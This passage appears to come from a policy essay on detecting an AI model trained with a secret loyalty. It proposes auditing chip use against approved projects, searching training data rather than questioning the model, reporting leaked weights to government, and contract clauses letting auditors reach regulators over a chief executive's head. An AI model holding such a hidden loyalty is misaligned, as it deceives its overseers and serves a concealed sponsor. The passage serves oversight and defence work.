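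An outside auditor should then compare the company's chip use with its list of approved projects to check for other unapproved projects. The auditor should also search the training data for signs of a secret loyalty, since this has worked better in experiments than questioning the model. If copies of the weights have left the company, it should tell the government immediately.

All this assumes that the company's leaders want to know the truth. If the sponsor is the chief executive, they may order the security staff to drop the matter and end the auditor's contract. The engineer would then need to reach someone the chief executive can't dismiss, such as a regulator. The company's audit contract should therefore let the auditor report serious findings to a regulator without the company's permission. The White House Accord doesn't require such a clause.
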